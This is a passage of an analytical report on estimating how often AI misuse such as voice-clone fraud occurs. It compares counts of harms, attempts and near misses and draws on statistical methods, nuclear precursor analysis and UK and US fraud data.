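# Harms, attempts and near misses as evidence for the base rate of AI misuse

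## What can be counted: harms, attempts and near misses

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to commit a crime or do some other harm, such as defrauding a company with a cloned voice. Its base rate is how often it happens per unit of time or exposure. Insurers want a base rate to set prices, and governments and AI developers want one to tell whether the problem is growing. Nobody observes this rate directly, so people estimate it by counting harms that victims suffered, attempts that somebody noticed, or near misses that stopped just short of harm.

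A count becomes a rate when it is divided by exposure. In aviation, exposure is measured in flight hours. US rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 aircraft years, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025). For AI misuse, exposure could be the number of users, accounts or payments, and the choice affects the rate. If detected fraud attempts double in a year while the number of users triples, the rate per user falls by a third.

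### One phone call, five endings

In an invented case, a fraudster finds recordings of a company's finance director online and asks a voice-cloning service to copy the voice. He plans to ring the finance office and order an urgent transfer of €200,000. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists a similar real case, a $25.6 million scam in which a finance worker paid out after a video call with a deepfaked executive.

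An attempt is an act meant to cause harm, whether or not it succeeds or anyone notices. A fraudster has therefore made an attempt as soon as their request reaches the AI service. The case may also count as a harm or a near miss, depending on what happens next.

1. The service refuses. If it logs the refusal as suspected fraud, the case is a detected attempt, meaning one that a bank, sensor, AI developer or victim noticed and recorded. It goes into no other count.
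2. The service makes the voice, but the employee finds the call odd and hangs up. This is a near miss: an event that got past at least one real barrier and could have caused harm, but did not. The barrier here was the service's own safeguard. Had the service had none, the employee would have been the first real barrier and the same call would be an attempt and nothing more. If the employee tells no one, the call leaves no trace in any record.
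3. The employee believes the voice and sends the money, and the bank's fraud screening holds the payment. This too is a near miss, two barriers deep, and the bank will probably record it as prevented fraud. It is a detected attempt as well, since the counts overlap.
4. The money leaves the account and the bank gets it back two days later. A completed harm is a misuse event in which a victim lost money, data, safety or something else of value, and for two days the company had lost €200,000. A tally of events shows one harm. A tally of net losses shows nothing.
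5. The money leaves and never comes back. The case is a completed harm on either tally, provided the company reports it.

### Where two definitions of an incident part ways

Much of the published data on AI harm consists of counts of "incidents", a word with no settled meaning. The most influential definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property, and "use" includes intentional misuse, so the definition covers voice-clone fraud. An "AI hazard" is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead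 to an incident, and this category includes near misses. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how language models use the same definitions to sort news reports into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

Wei and Heim define an incident as any event that caused harm or could have done so, which puts near misses and harm events in the same category. They acknowledge that their scheme is inconsistent with the OECD's.

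To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts like the one above in a year, and the attempts end as follows.

| Ending | Attempts | Perset and Aranda | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service refuses | 600 | Hazard at most | Probably no incident |
| The employee hangs up | 300 | Hazard | Incident (near miss) |
| The bank holds the payment | 60 | Hazard | Incident (near miss) |
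| The company pays, then recovers the money | 25 | Incident | Incident (harm event) |
| The company pays and loses the money | 15 | Incident | Incident (harm event) |

The top row requires some interpretation. Wei and Heim describe a near miss as an event that did not lead to harm, generally because of circumstances outside the AI system's control. Their example is a political deepfake that social media platforms removed before it spread. A refusal fits this description poorly because it comes from the system itself.

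The same year therefore yields 40 incidents under the OECD definition and 400 under the broader one. If the bank improves its screening and next year stops 30 of the 40 payments that would have got through, OECD incidents fall by three quarters. The broader count stays at 400, because those 30 cases have moved from harm event to near miss. Two people using different series could therefore disagree about whether voice-clone fraud had fallen sharply or stayed the same, without either having made a mistake.

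As it stands, the OECD's hazard count can't serve as the missing count of near misses, because Perset and Aranda also place AI-related risks under hazards. A news story about a cloning service with weak safeguards can therefore fall into the same category as a payment that a bank stopped at the last minute. Wei and Heim instead use "hazard" for a condition or capability that enables a system to cause harm and "situation" for a hazard exposed to an environment where it could do so, and neither is an incident because neither is an event.

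Other sources differ on whether they count near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event", according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, took events from the OECD monitor that no curated database covered and kept only those in which harm had occurred, which excluded any near misses among them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most policy definitions require realised harm, and lists the border between a realised incident and a near miss as an unsolved problem.

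Analysts also have to decide how to count repeats. A fraudster who rings forty companies in an afternoon could be counted as making one attempt or forty. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), the manual for a large dataset at the University of Maryland, counts four truck bombs that explode almost together in different parts of a city as four incidents. Either convention can work for fraud, so long as the analyst uses the same one for attempts and successes.

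### Stopped early, or failed late

The 960 attempts that ended without harm in the invented year varied widely in how close they came to causing it. The first barrier stopped 600 of them, but 60 got past two barriers and would have caused the company a loss if the bank's screening had not stopped them.

An attempt's nearness to harm can be measured by its chance of ending in harm from the stage it reached. Of 1,000 requests to the cloning service, 400 got past it. Of those 400 calls, 100 persuaded the employee, and of those 100 payments, 40 went through. So an attempt had a 4% chance of ending in harm when it reached the service, 10% when it reached the employee and 40% when it reached the bank. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has graded events at power plants in a similar way since 1979. Its staff calculate the probability that an event would have led to core damage if more equipment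 had failed, and they call the event a "precursor" if that probability is at least one in a million. Nobody has comparable probabilities for most kinds of AI misuse, but even a rough note of which barrier stopped an attempt would preserve most of the information.

Existing definitions of a near miss often discard that information. Article 6 of the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive counts both events that somebody successfully prevented and events that did not materialise. On a literal reading, every blocked phishing email could qualify. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss much more narrowly, as an event in which chance helped to avert failure. By that definition, a payment that failed because the fraudster mistyped an account number is clearly a near miss, but a payment held by well-designed screening may not be.

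Safety researchers draw the same contrast by calling a near miss "resilient" if prevention worked and "vulnerable" if luck did. But AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* cautions that these are two ways of seeing the same event more than two kinds of event. The employee who hung up may have remembered a training course, or may just have been in a hurry. The phone log would look the same either way, even though the two explanations lead to opposite lessons for next year.

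Another difficulty is that attempts stopped early may not have been serious. Someone who asks a cloning service for an executive's voice might be a thief, a prankster or a journalist testing the safeguards. A thief refused by one service may also try three more, so one planned fraud can be counted as four detected attempts. The Global Terrorism Database deals with this by counting only attackers who were "out the door", on their way to carry out the attack. It includes an arsonist whom police intercept before he lights the fire, as an unsuccessful attack, but excludes planning, reconnaissance and acquiring supplies. Obtaining a cloned voice is much like acquiring supplies, so a similar rule would exclude the 600 refusals and leave 400 attempts for the year.

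That rule gives certainty about intent but excludes many plots. START's *Comparing Failed, Foiled, Completed and Successful Terrorist Attacks* describes a separate dataset that includes plots the authorities broke up early. It holds 121 jihadist-linked plots against the US homeland from 1993 onwards. Only 15 succeeded completely. The authorities or others wholly or partly foiled 82%, and most of the foiled plots involved government surveillance or informants who became involved early. Counting only attacks under way would have missed many of these. But when an informant was involved from the beginning, it is hard to say how many of the plotters would ever have acted.

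The choice of what to count can change researchers' conclusions as well as the totals. In *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley studied jihadism in Europe and found that common research designs for predicting terrorism can give different results for plots and for executed attacks. Adjusting for how capable the state's security services were did not remove the problem.

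### The basic identity

A simple product ties the counts together. Murray and colleagues, who work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, build their models of AI-enabled attacks from four factors:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × success probability × harm per success

or, in symbols, L = A × r × p × h. Here A is the number of people or groups attempting this kind of crime, r is how many attempts each makes in a year, p is the success probability (the chance that an attempt ends in completed harm) and h is the average damage when it does. An attack usually has several steps, so p is itself a product of the chances of getting through each one. In the invented year, p = 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.04. With 50 fraudsters making 20 attempts each, and €200,000 at stake every time, L comes to 50 × 20 × 0.04 × €200,000 = €8 million. If one counts only the money that never came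 back, h drops to €75,000 and L to €3 million.

Averaging the success rate over people leads to an underestimate when those who make more attempts also succeed more often. Suppose 40 of the fraudsters are amateurs who make 10 attempts each and succeed 1% of the time, while the other 10 are professionals who make 60 each and succeed 6% of the time. That still gives 1,000 attempts and 40 successes. But the average fraudster's success rate is only 2%, and an analyst who used that figure in the formula would predict 20 successes, half the true number. The analyst can avoid this error by averaging over attempts instead of people, or by modelling the two groups separately. Murray and colleagues build a separate model for each combination of actor, target and method that they select.

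Each count bears on a different part of the product:

- Detected attempts carry information about A × r. They can separate the two factors only if the record shows who made each attempt, as an AI developer's account data sometimes can.
- Near misses, sorted by the barrier that stopped them, carry information about the steps inside p. They show where attempts are getting through and where they are still failing.
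- Completed harms give A × r × p as a single number, and the sums lost give h. They can't separate the first three factors. Forty successes fit 1,000 attempts at 4%, and they fit 4,000 attempts at 1% equally well.

All of this assumes complete records, but in practice every count also depends on the detection probability, the chance that someone notices and records an event of a given kind.

The identity also helps separate three meanings of "escalation", and a count that gives good warning of one may give no warning of another. The word can mean a rise in the number of harms, which happens when A, r or p goes up without an offsetting fall in the others. It can mean a rise in h, the damage per event. Or it can mean the arrival of a new kind of harm, in which case the old product is of little help, because the new harm needs its own four factors and there is no history from which to estimate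 them.

### The case for each count

The argument for counting completed harms is that they are what everyone is trying to prevent, and that a bank or a court can check a missing sum of money. They can also be used to check forecasts. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damages and the yearly figures show no effect, there is good reason to review the model.

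Counting attempts shows what offenders are trying to do, even when defences stop them. START argues that a comprehensive picture of the terrorist threat must include the plans that failed. Hegghammer and Ketchley likewise consider plots, despite their limitations, a more complete measure of terrorist activity than attacks.

Near misses are more common than serious harms and show which safeguards failed, so they appeal to people who want to learn before damage is done. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries record near misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

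## What the statistics say about each count

An estimate of a base rate can be wrong because of noise or bias. Noise is chance variation, which matters most when the count is small and shrinks as events accumulate. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as an undercount because most events go unrecorded, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. Completed harms are usually few, so their count is noisy. Attempts run into the thousands, so their count has little noise, but estimating harms from them requires multiplying by a success probability. If that probability is wrong, the estimate is biased however many attempts there are.

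### Six harms or three thousand attempts

Suppose a country records 6 voice-clone thefts in 3 years. The best estimate of the rate is 2 a year. If thefts happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. A 95% interval then contains the averages under which a count of 6 would not be surprising. It runs from 2.2 to 13.1 thefts over the three years, or about 0.7 to 4.4 a year, so the top of the range is about six times the bottom.

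Suppose banks also log 3,000 attempts in the same period. The same calculation gives 1,000 attempts a year, give or take 4%. But if the analyst knows only that between 0.1% and 1% of attempts succeed, the estimate is 1 to 10 thefts a year, which is a wider range than the one from the six thefts alone. Logging more attempts would not narrow this range, because it comes from uncertainty about the success rate.

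The analyst could estimate the success probability from the same data, as 6 out of 3,000, or 0.2%. Multiplying 1,000 attempts a year by 0.2% again gives 2 harms a year, with the same wide interval, because the estimate still depends on the same six thefts. Counting attempts makes the estimate of harm more precise only when the success probability comes from another source, such as a controlled test, and is accurate to better than that factor of six.

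Counts of attempts are much better than counts of harms for spotting change. Suppose the true rate of harm doubles from 2 a year to 4. An alarm set at six harms in a year would go off by chance in fewer than 2% of years at the old rate, but it would have only about a 21% chance of going off in the first year after the doubling. A doubling of attempts from 1,000 a year to 2,000 would be obvious within a couple of weeks. The effect on harm would also depend on the probability that an attempt succeeds. If better defences had halved that probability, the rate of harm would be unchanged.

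The Poisson interval is too narrow when events come in batches. If two gangs committed three thefts each, the six thefts count as only two independent events, and the interval widens to roughly 0.2 to 7 thefts a year. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) have the same problem with reactors in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. They count five core-damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, a rate of 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years with an interval from 1 to 10. Three of the five were in neighbouring units at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, and experts disagree about whether to count those as three accidents.

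### What a doubling of records can mean

So far the example has assumed that the records are complete. In practice,

recorded count = true count × detection probability

on average. If records of attempts go from 200 to 400, attempts may have doubled, or detection may have improved from 10% to 20%. Attempts may even have halved while detection quadrupled.

In the usual statistical model, the true number of events is a Poisson count with average λ, and each event is recorded with probability d. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) builds on this model. When d is the same for every event, the recorded count is also Poisson, with average d × λ. An average of 2,000 attempts with 10% detection therefore produces the same distribution of records as an average of 400 with 50% detection, and the recorded count alone can't distinguish the two. *Analysis and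 Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) describes the same ambiguity in health statistics. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) shows that in ecology, no number of chance sightings of animals and plants can resolve it.

Incomplete detection also distorts the estimated success probability, because people report successes and failures at different rates. Suppose 40 of 1,000 scam calls end in theft, and people report half of the thefts but a tenth of the failed calls. The records would then show 20 thefts and 96 failed calls, an apparent success rate of 17% when the true rate is 4%. A campaign that persuaded people to report more failed calls would lower the apparent rate even if the true rate stayed the same.

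Some statisticians have tried to estimate the detection probability from changes in counts over time. One group estimated reporting rates for several diseases by assuming that each period's true count depends directly only on the previous period's count. *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) points out that the estimates rely on this assumption, and that relaxing it makes the reporting rates ambiguous again. For a family of epidemic models, *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) finds that models with different reporting probabilities can fit a series almost equally well, so estimating the probability generally requires information from outside the series.

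*Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability* (2026) describes a partial exception, showing that sightings can in theory separate the two quantities if detection varies from place to place and follows a particular mathematical form. In its simulations, repeated observation considerably improved estimates of relative differences, but the absolute level stayed much less certain. For misuse, that would mean learning where or when attempts are more common without learning how many there are.

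### What can separate events from detection

One remedy is to use a detector that does not change. For example, a bank could keep a set of decoy phone numbers and count the cloned-voice calls they receive each year. If the decoys receive the same small share of all such calls every year, a doubling of their count means that the total has doubled, though the total itself remains unknown. The method fails if fraudsters learn to recognise the decoys, because the count would then fall while the crime continued.

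A survey can be used to estimate the total number of attempts. Suppose a country has 10,000 companies, and a random sample of 1,000 reports 20 attempts in the past year, which scales up to 200 nationally. If police recorded 50, the detection probability is about 25%, and an analyst can divide later police counts by 0.25 to estimate total attempts, as long as reporting habits stay the same. With only 20 attempts in the sample, though, sampling error alone means the detection probability could be anywhere from about 16% to 41%. The survey also misses calls that companies never recognised as fraudulent.

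The third approach is capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a later catch. It needs two independent lists. Suppose a bank's list has 200 attempts, an AI developer's list has 150, and 30 attempts appear on both. The bank caught 30 of the developer's 150, or 20%. If the bank is equally good at catching attempts the developer missed, its 200 are 20% of the total, which must be about 1,000:

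total = (first list × second list) ÷ overlap = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 320 different attempts, so about 680 escaped both. Sampling error puts the total between roughly 700 and 1,250.

Several assumptions hold this up:

- Both lists cover the same population of attempts, over the same period.
- The analyst can tell when two entries describe the same attempt. If matching misses 10 of the 30 shared cases, the estimate jumps to 1,500.
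- Appearing on one list doesn't make an attempt more likely to appear on the other. If the bank passes its cases to the developer, the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low.
- Attempts are about equally easy to catch, at least for one of the lists.

The last condition is the hardest to satisfy for crime. Suppose half of 1,000 attempts are clumsy and each list records 40% of them, while the other half are skilful and each list records 5%. Each list then has 225 attempts, about 81 appear on both, and the formula gives around 620 instead of 1,000. Most of the missing attempts are skilful ones, which are presumably also more likely to succeed. A third list lets an analyst test for some of this dependence, but the total still leaves out attempts that no list could record.

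Duplicate reports within a single list can also help estimate how many incidents go unreported. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses the first report of an incident as proof that it exists, and estimates the reporting rate from the reports that follow. For example, if a fake investment page draws further complaints at 0.2 a day, a similar page that stays up for ten days has a chance of e^−2, or about 14%, of drawing none. The method suits incidents that many people can see for a while, unlike a single phone call, which is over in minutes and which usually only one person could report.

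### When no harm has happened yet

The newest kinds of misuse may have no recorded harms, but attempts at them could still have some chance of succeeding. If each of n attempts has the same independent probability p of succeeding, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this equal to 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, that bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

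After 1,000 attempts without harm, the success probability could therefore still be as high as about 0.3%. At 5,000 attempts a year, that would mean up to 15 harms a year. Calculating from elapsed time gives the same bound, because 1,000 attempts take about ten weeks at that rate, and ten weeks without harm are compatible with 15 harms a year. To lower the bound to one harm a year, the analyst would need 15,000 attempts without harm, which would take three years.

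The rule also holds only if any harm would have been noticed. If victims report only half of their losses, the bound doubles to 0.6%, or 30 harms a year. The attempts must be independent trials too. A thousand runs of one script against one defence are close to a single trial, and their failure is weak evidence that a different script would fail.

Nuclear engineers have the same problem on a longer timescale. Wheatley and colleagues calculate that if the true frequency of core damage were one in 100,000 reactor-years, there would be an 86% chance of no such accident in the world's 15,000 reactor-years of experience. An industry several times more dangerous could easily have had no accidents too. *The fair reward problem* (2019) concludes that where accidents are rare, their absence is a poor measure of performance, and that near misses should count as well.

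### Counting near misses by how close they came

Precursor weighting counts each near miss as the probability that it would have become a harm. If an analyst finds four near misses in two years and assigns them probabilities of 0.10, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01, the total is 0.17 expected harms, or 0.085 a year, which is about one every twelve years. A plain count would give two near misses a year, without estimating how much harm to expect. If the analyst knew only that no harm had occurred in those two years, they could rule out only rates above about 1.5 harms a year.

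Wheatley and colleagues reason that every accident begins with some condition, such as a loss of power, so the expected number of accidents is the sum, over all conditions, of the chance that the condition arises times the chance that it then leads to an accident. Analysts often don't know how likely each condition was, but they know which ones arose, so they set the probability of those to 1 and the rest to 0. This reduces the estimate to the sum, over the observed near misses, of the chance that each would lead to an accident. Dividing that sum by exposure gives a rate.

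The method uses information that a count of harms leaves out, but the largest weights dominate the result. In the example, the first near miss accounts for 59% of the total. If a second analyst gave it a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.10, the yearly figure would fall by almost half.

### The nuclear precursor programme

The longest-running use of the method is the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which grades events at nuclear plants. The agency set it up shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, according to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004). A review committee had recommended the year before that the agency analyse precursors as they occurred.

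The programme has nearly complete records, which nobody studying AI misuse has. US law requires plants to report failures of safety functions and departures from their licence conditions. The NRC keeps inspectors permanently at every plant and penalties are severe, so Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute. The probability of detecting a reportable event is therefore close to 1.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains what happens to the reports. A contractor screens out about 85% of them. For the rest, analysts take a computer model of the particular plant, change it to reflect what broke and ask how likely core damage then was. The calculation depends on the kind of event:

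- If something happened that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, the analysts set its probability to 1 and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would have failed.
- If equipment was broken but nothing tested it, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

*Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) gives the formula for the second kind. If the frequency of core damage is F₀ normally and F₁ with the fault, and the fault lasts for a time T, then

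increase in probability = (1 − e^(−F₁T)) − (1 − e^(−F₀T)) ≈ (F₁ − F₀) × T

For example, a broken backup generator might raise the frequency from 1 to 5 in 100,000 a year. If nobody noticed for three months, the increase in probability would be 4 in 100,000 a year times a quarter of a year, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the threshold for a precursor. The NRC calls an event a "significant" precursor at one in a thousand or higher. One such event, a 1985 loss of cooling water at the Davis-Besse plant that an operator's error made worse, reached one in a hundred.

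*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 165 event reports and 10 precursors for 2024, one of which came from an inspection instead of a report. Over the decade to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them made up about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried nearly 70 times as much risk as each of the other 72. A plain count would be the same for a year with one of those two and a year with one ordinary precursor.

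Plain counts are still useful for locating weaknesses. Hunter found no significant trend in total risk, but 16 precursors in the past three years involved failed emergency diesel generators, which ties the record for any three-year period.

### Objections to adding up near misses

One objection is that the sum counts some of the risk twice. In the invented year of voice-clone fraud, an analyst who weights every case by its chance of harm at the last stage it reached would add 300 hang-ups at 0.10, 60 held payments at 0.40 and 40 completed thefts at 1. The total is 94, more than twice the 40 harms that occurred.

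It is a mistake to count the thefts in full and also give the failures partial weight for the harm they might have caused. The analyst should choose one stage and give every case that reached it the same weight, including those that ended in harm. Either stage then gives 40 thefts, from 400 calls × 0.10 at the employee's stage or 100 payments × 0.40 at the bank's.

Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, show that the simple sum of conditional probabilities overestimates the rate of severe core damage, and offer a Bayesian method that uses successes as well as failures. The size of the overestimate in practice is harder to determine. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares the simple sum with three alternatives on data from 1990 to 1993, but the bias can be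 assessed only on theoretical grounds because nobody knows the true frequency.

When a reactor shuts down unexpectedly while equipment is also broken, NRC analysts calculate both kinds of probability and keep the higher one instead of adding them. They also check that they haven't counted planned maintenance twice, since the plant models already allow for it.

The objection goes back to the programme's first study, which covered 1969 to 1979. That study examined about 19,400 reports, selected 169 precursors and estimated the frequency of severe core damage at between 1.7 and 4.5 per thousand reactor-years. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body, objected to adding actual failures to the probabilities of failures that never happened. The study had given Three Mile Island a weight of 1, which alone contributes 2.3 per thousand over the study's 432 reactor-years.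 Wheatley and colleagues agree that this overcounts, since the valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island might have closed.

Science Applications, the firm that had done much of the work, commissioned a reply from a separate team. In *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) defended adding up near misses to estimate the underlying frequency, but conceded that the sum was not a forecast. Plants had repaired many of the faults that caused the near misses, so the old probabilities no longer applied. They recommended using the sum as an indicator, to rank events and compare periods.

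Another objection is that the weights depend heavily on the model and the people using it. In 1975 a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant disabled several safety systems. The first study estimated a 39% chance that the fire would have led to core damage, whereas the Institute put the chance below 0.4%. The two used similar event trees, the branching diagrams that trace how an accident could develop, but differed mainly in their judgement of whether operators could have restored the failed systems. For high-pressure cooling, for instance, the study treated failure as certain, while the Institute assumed a 5% chance of it.

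Basin and colleagues reply that a ranking doesn't need precise probabilities, and that the study did put the obviously serious events near the top. This is only partly convincing, because their own comparison includes an event that the study ranked ninth and the Institute ranked 42nd.

Models can also be incomplete. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models had not captured 30% of US precursors between 2000 and 2010. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants an absolute figure, but analysts found it by studying near misses, whereas a count of harms would have revealed it only after an accident. Sattison treats events that don't fit any modelled sequence as a sign that the model may need work.

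Comparisons over time need stable rules, which the programme has not always had. Sattison lists repeated changes to the screening criteria and the models, and advises against inferring overall risk trends from the reports up to 1997. Changing the criteria affects the count in the same way as changing the detection probability.

All of these difficulties are worse for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers can divide a power grid into parts with known failure rates, but can't do the same with a modern neural network. It recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. If the four weights above could all be too high or all too low by up to a factor of three, the estimate of 0.085 harms a year would become a range of about 0.03 to 0.26.

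The right weight can also change when the surrounding system changes. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) separates the chance that an AI system fails from the chance that the failure leads to harm. The second chance depends on how much the system does without human approval. The paper uses the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. It puts the chance of harm from such a fault at 90% under the firm's level of automation and 15% with emergency stops and human approval. Both figures are assumptions, but it is plausible that these safeguards make harm less likely. A near miss in which a clerk stopped a payment therefore deserves a higher weight once the company has replaced the clerk with software.

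### What unreported events could hide

When no survey or second list is available, an analyst can still calculate the range of answers that the data allow. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as partial identification, and Srivastava and Sah suggest applying it to databases of AI incidents. The analyst begins with no assumptions about the missing cases, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range.

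Suppose a voice-cloning service identifies 1,000 fraudulent requests that got past its safeguards. It learns what happened in 600 cases, of which 24 ended in theft. The success rate could then be anywhere from 2.4%, if none of the other 400 requests succeeded, to 42.4%, if all of them did.

Suppose the analyst assumes that the unknown cases succeeded at least as often as the known ones, because successful thieves have more reason to stay hidden, but no more than three times as often. The known cases succeeded 4% of the time, so the unknown ones include between 16 and 48 thefts, and the range narrows to between 4% and 7.2%. Readers who reject the factor of three can substitute their own.

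The number of missing cases is often unknown too, so the analyst has to set limits on the detection probability instead. Suppose recorded thefts rise from 200 one year to 300 the next. If victims report between 20% and 80% of thefts each year, there were 250 to 1,000 thefts in the first year and 375 to 1,500 in the second. The true number could have fallen by more than half or risen sixfold. The total money lost is even harder to bound because one unreported theft can be larger than all the reported ones together, so the analyst also needs a ceiling on the loss per case.

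A limit on how much detection could have *changed* is more useful for judging a trend. Records rose by half in this example, so the share of thefts that victims report would have had to grow by half to explain the whole rise. If that share grew by no more than a quarter, thefts rose by at least 20%, whatever the share was at the start.

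## Fraud statistics: victim surveys, complaints and bank records

Fraud is a good subject for trying these calculations on real figures because several organisations count it in different ways. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks a sample of people in England and Wales about their experiences of fraud. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) collects the records of 35 British banks, card issuers and payment firms, and Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives UK Finance's newest figures. In the United States, the FBI counts complaints made to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. All three totals include AI-enabled fraud.

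| | Crime Survey for England and Wales | UK Finance | FBI complaint centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Interviews with a sample of households | Returns from member firms | Forms that victims fill in online |
| Coverage | People aged 16 and over living in households | Customers of those firms, including businesses | Anyone who complains |
| Unit | One incident | One defrauded card or account | One complaint |
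| Fraud without a loss | Included | Left out of cases; some appears as a "prevented" sum | Included if someone complains |
| Latest total | 4.5 million incidents, year to June 2026 | £659.5 million lost, first half of 2026 | 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion lost, 2025 |

### What the Crime Survey counts

Interviewers for the Crime Survey ask people face to face about the previous 12 months, including crimes they never reported. For the year to March 2025, ONS estimated 4.2 million frauds, 31% more than a year earlier and the most since the survey's first fraud estimates, for the year to March 2017. About 3 million involved a loss, and in 2.1 million of those the victim got all the money back. The total therefore divides into:

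- 1.2 million frauds without a loss (29%)
- 2.1 million with a loss that somebody fully reimbursed (50%)
- 0.9 million in which the victim bore some or all of the loss (21%)

The total includes frauds without a loss because the definition of fraud covers causing a "risk of loss". In money terms these 1.2 million are attempts or near misses, so an analyst who wants completed harms should start from 3 million. Going down to 0.9 million would be a mistake for most purposes, because a refund often only moves the loss to the bank while the fraudster keeps the proceeds. In the invented voice-clone case, by contrast, the bank recovered the stolen money.

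The number of incidents is also a poor guide to the sums involved. Of the victims who lost money, 70% lost less than £250 and 1% lost £10,000 or more.

The survey leaves out businesses, so it can't include a cloned-voice call to a company's finance office, whether or not the fraud succeeds. In a separate Home Office survey of businesses, 27% of firms with employees had experienced fraud in the previous year.

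Survey figures also describe an earlier period than their dates suggest. The figure for the year to March 2025 includes interviews from April 2024, which cover crimes as far back as April 2023, so the average incident in it happened around April 2024. In its newest release, on 22 October 2026, ONS estimated 4.5 million fraud incidents for the year to June 2026, an 11% rise. The average incident in that figure happened around July 2025.

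### Why recorded reports can move the other way

Until December 2025, victims in England and Wales could report fraud to a national service called Action Fraud. It recorded 299,046 frauds in the year to March 2025, 4% fewer than the year before, while the survey estimate rose by 31%. Action Fraud received about 7 reports for every 100 frauds estimated by the survey, down from nearly 10 the year before. The reporting rate for individuals must be even lower, because some of the reports came from businesses.

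ONS warns that many fraud victims never report, and its survey suggests some reasons. In 40% of frauds, victims said they had not been affected at all. Most losses were small, and most victims who lost money got it back. In 13% of incidents, the victim felt shame, embarrassment or self-blame. If people mainly report large losses that nobody has refunded, police records will overstate the average loss and understate the number of frauds.

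The two sources disagree even more about computer misuse, which covers hacking and viruses. In the year to March 2025 the survey estimate fell by 32%, to 692,000 incidents, while reports to Action Fraud rose by 36%, from 40,832 to 55,576. If both series described the same crimes, the number of reports per incident would have had to double:

1.36 ÷ 0.68 = 2

There were about 4 reports per 100 incidents in the first year and 8 in the second. The rise in reports came mainly from hacking of social media and email accounts. The survey also covers this hacking, but it found a 36% fall in the wider category of unauthorised access to personal information.

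The survey's lag of about six months might explain part of the gap between the survey and the reports, but the gap did not close. In the year to June 2026 the survey figure was 817,000, about a fifth below its level in the year to March 2024, while reports had risen by about half, to 62,241. Anyone using the reports to look for AI-assisted hacking would have seen a surge that the survey does not support.

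A change in who supplies data can have an even larger effect. In the year to June 2026, UK Finance passed around a million fraud reports to the police system, 79% more than in the previous year. ONS attributes this mainly to greater engagement with UK Finance's members. The system also changed in December 2025, when Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud, and ONS expects that some of the 15% rise in the public's own reports came from the improved service. These are changes in detection probability. The survey found that fraud rose by 11% over the same period, about a seventh of the rise in UK Finance's reports.

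### What counts as a case at a bank

UK Finance counts a case only if someone suffered a financial loss. An attempt that fails for any reason is not a "confirmed case". Losses are gross, so money that a bank later recovers stays in the total. The figures cover two kinds of fraud:

- In *unauthorised* fraud, a criminal makes the payment without the account holder's permission, for example with stolen card details. Losses in 2025 were £703.4 million, from 3.81 million cases.
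- In *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks the account holder into making the payment. Losses were £576.4 million, from 248,070 cases.

UK Finance also reports that the industry prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, or 70p in every £1 that criminals attempted to steal:

1,680.9 ÷ (1,680.9 + 703.4) = 0.70

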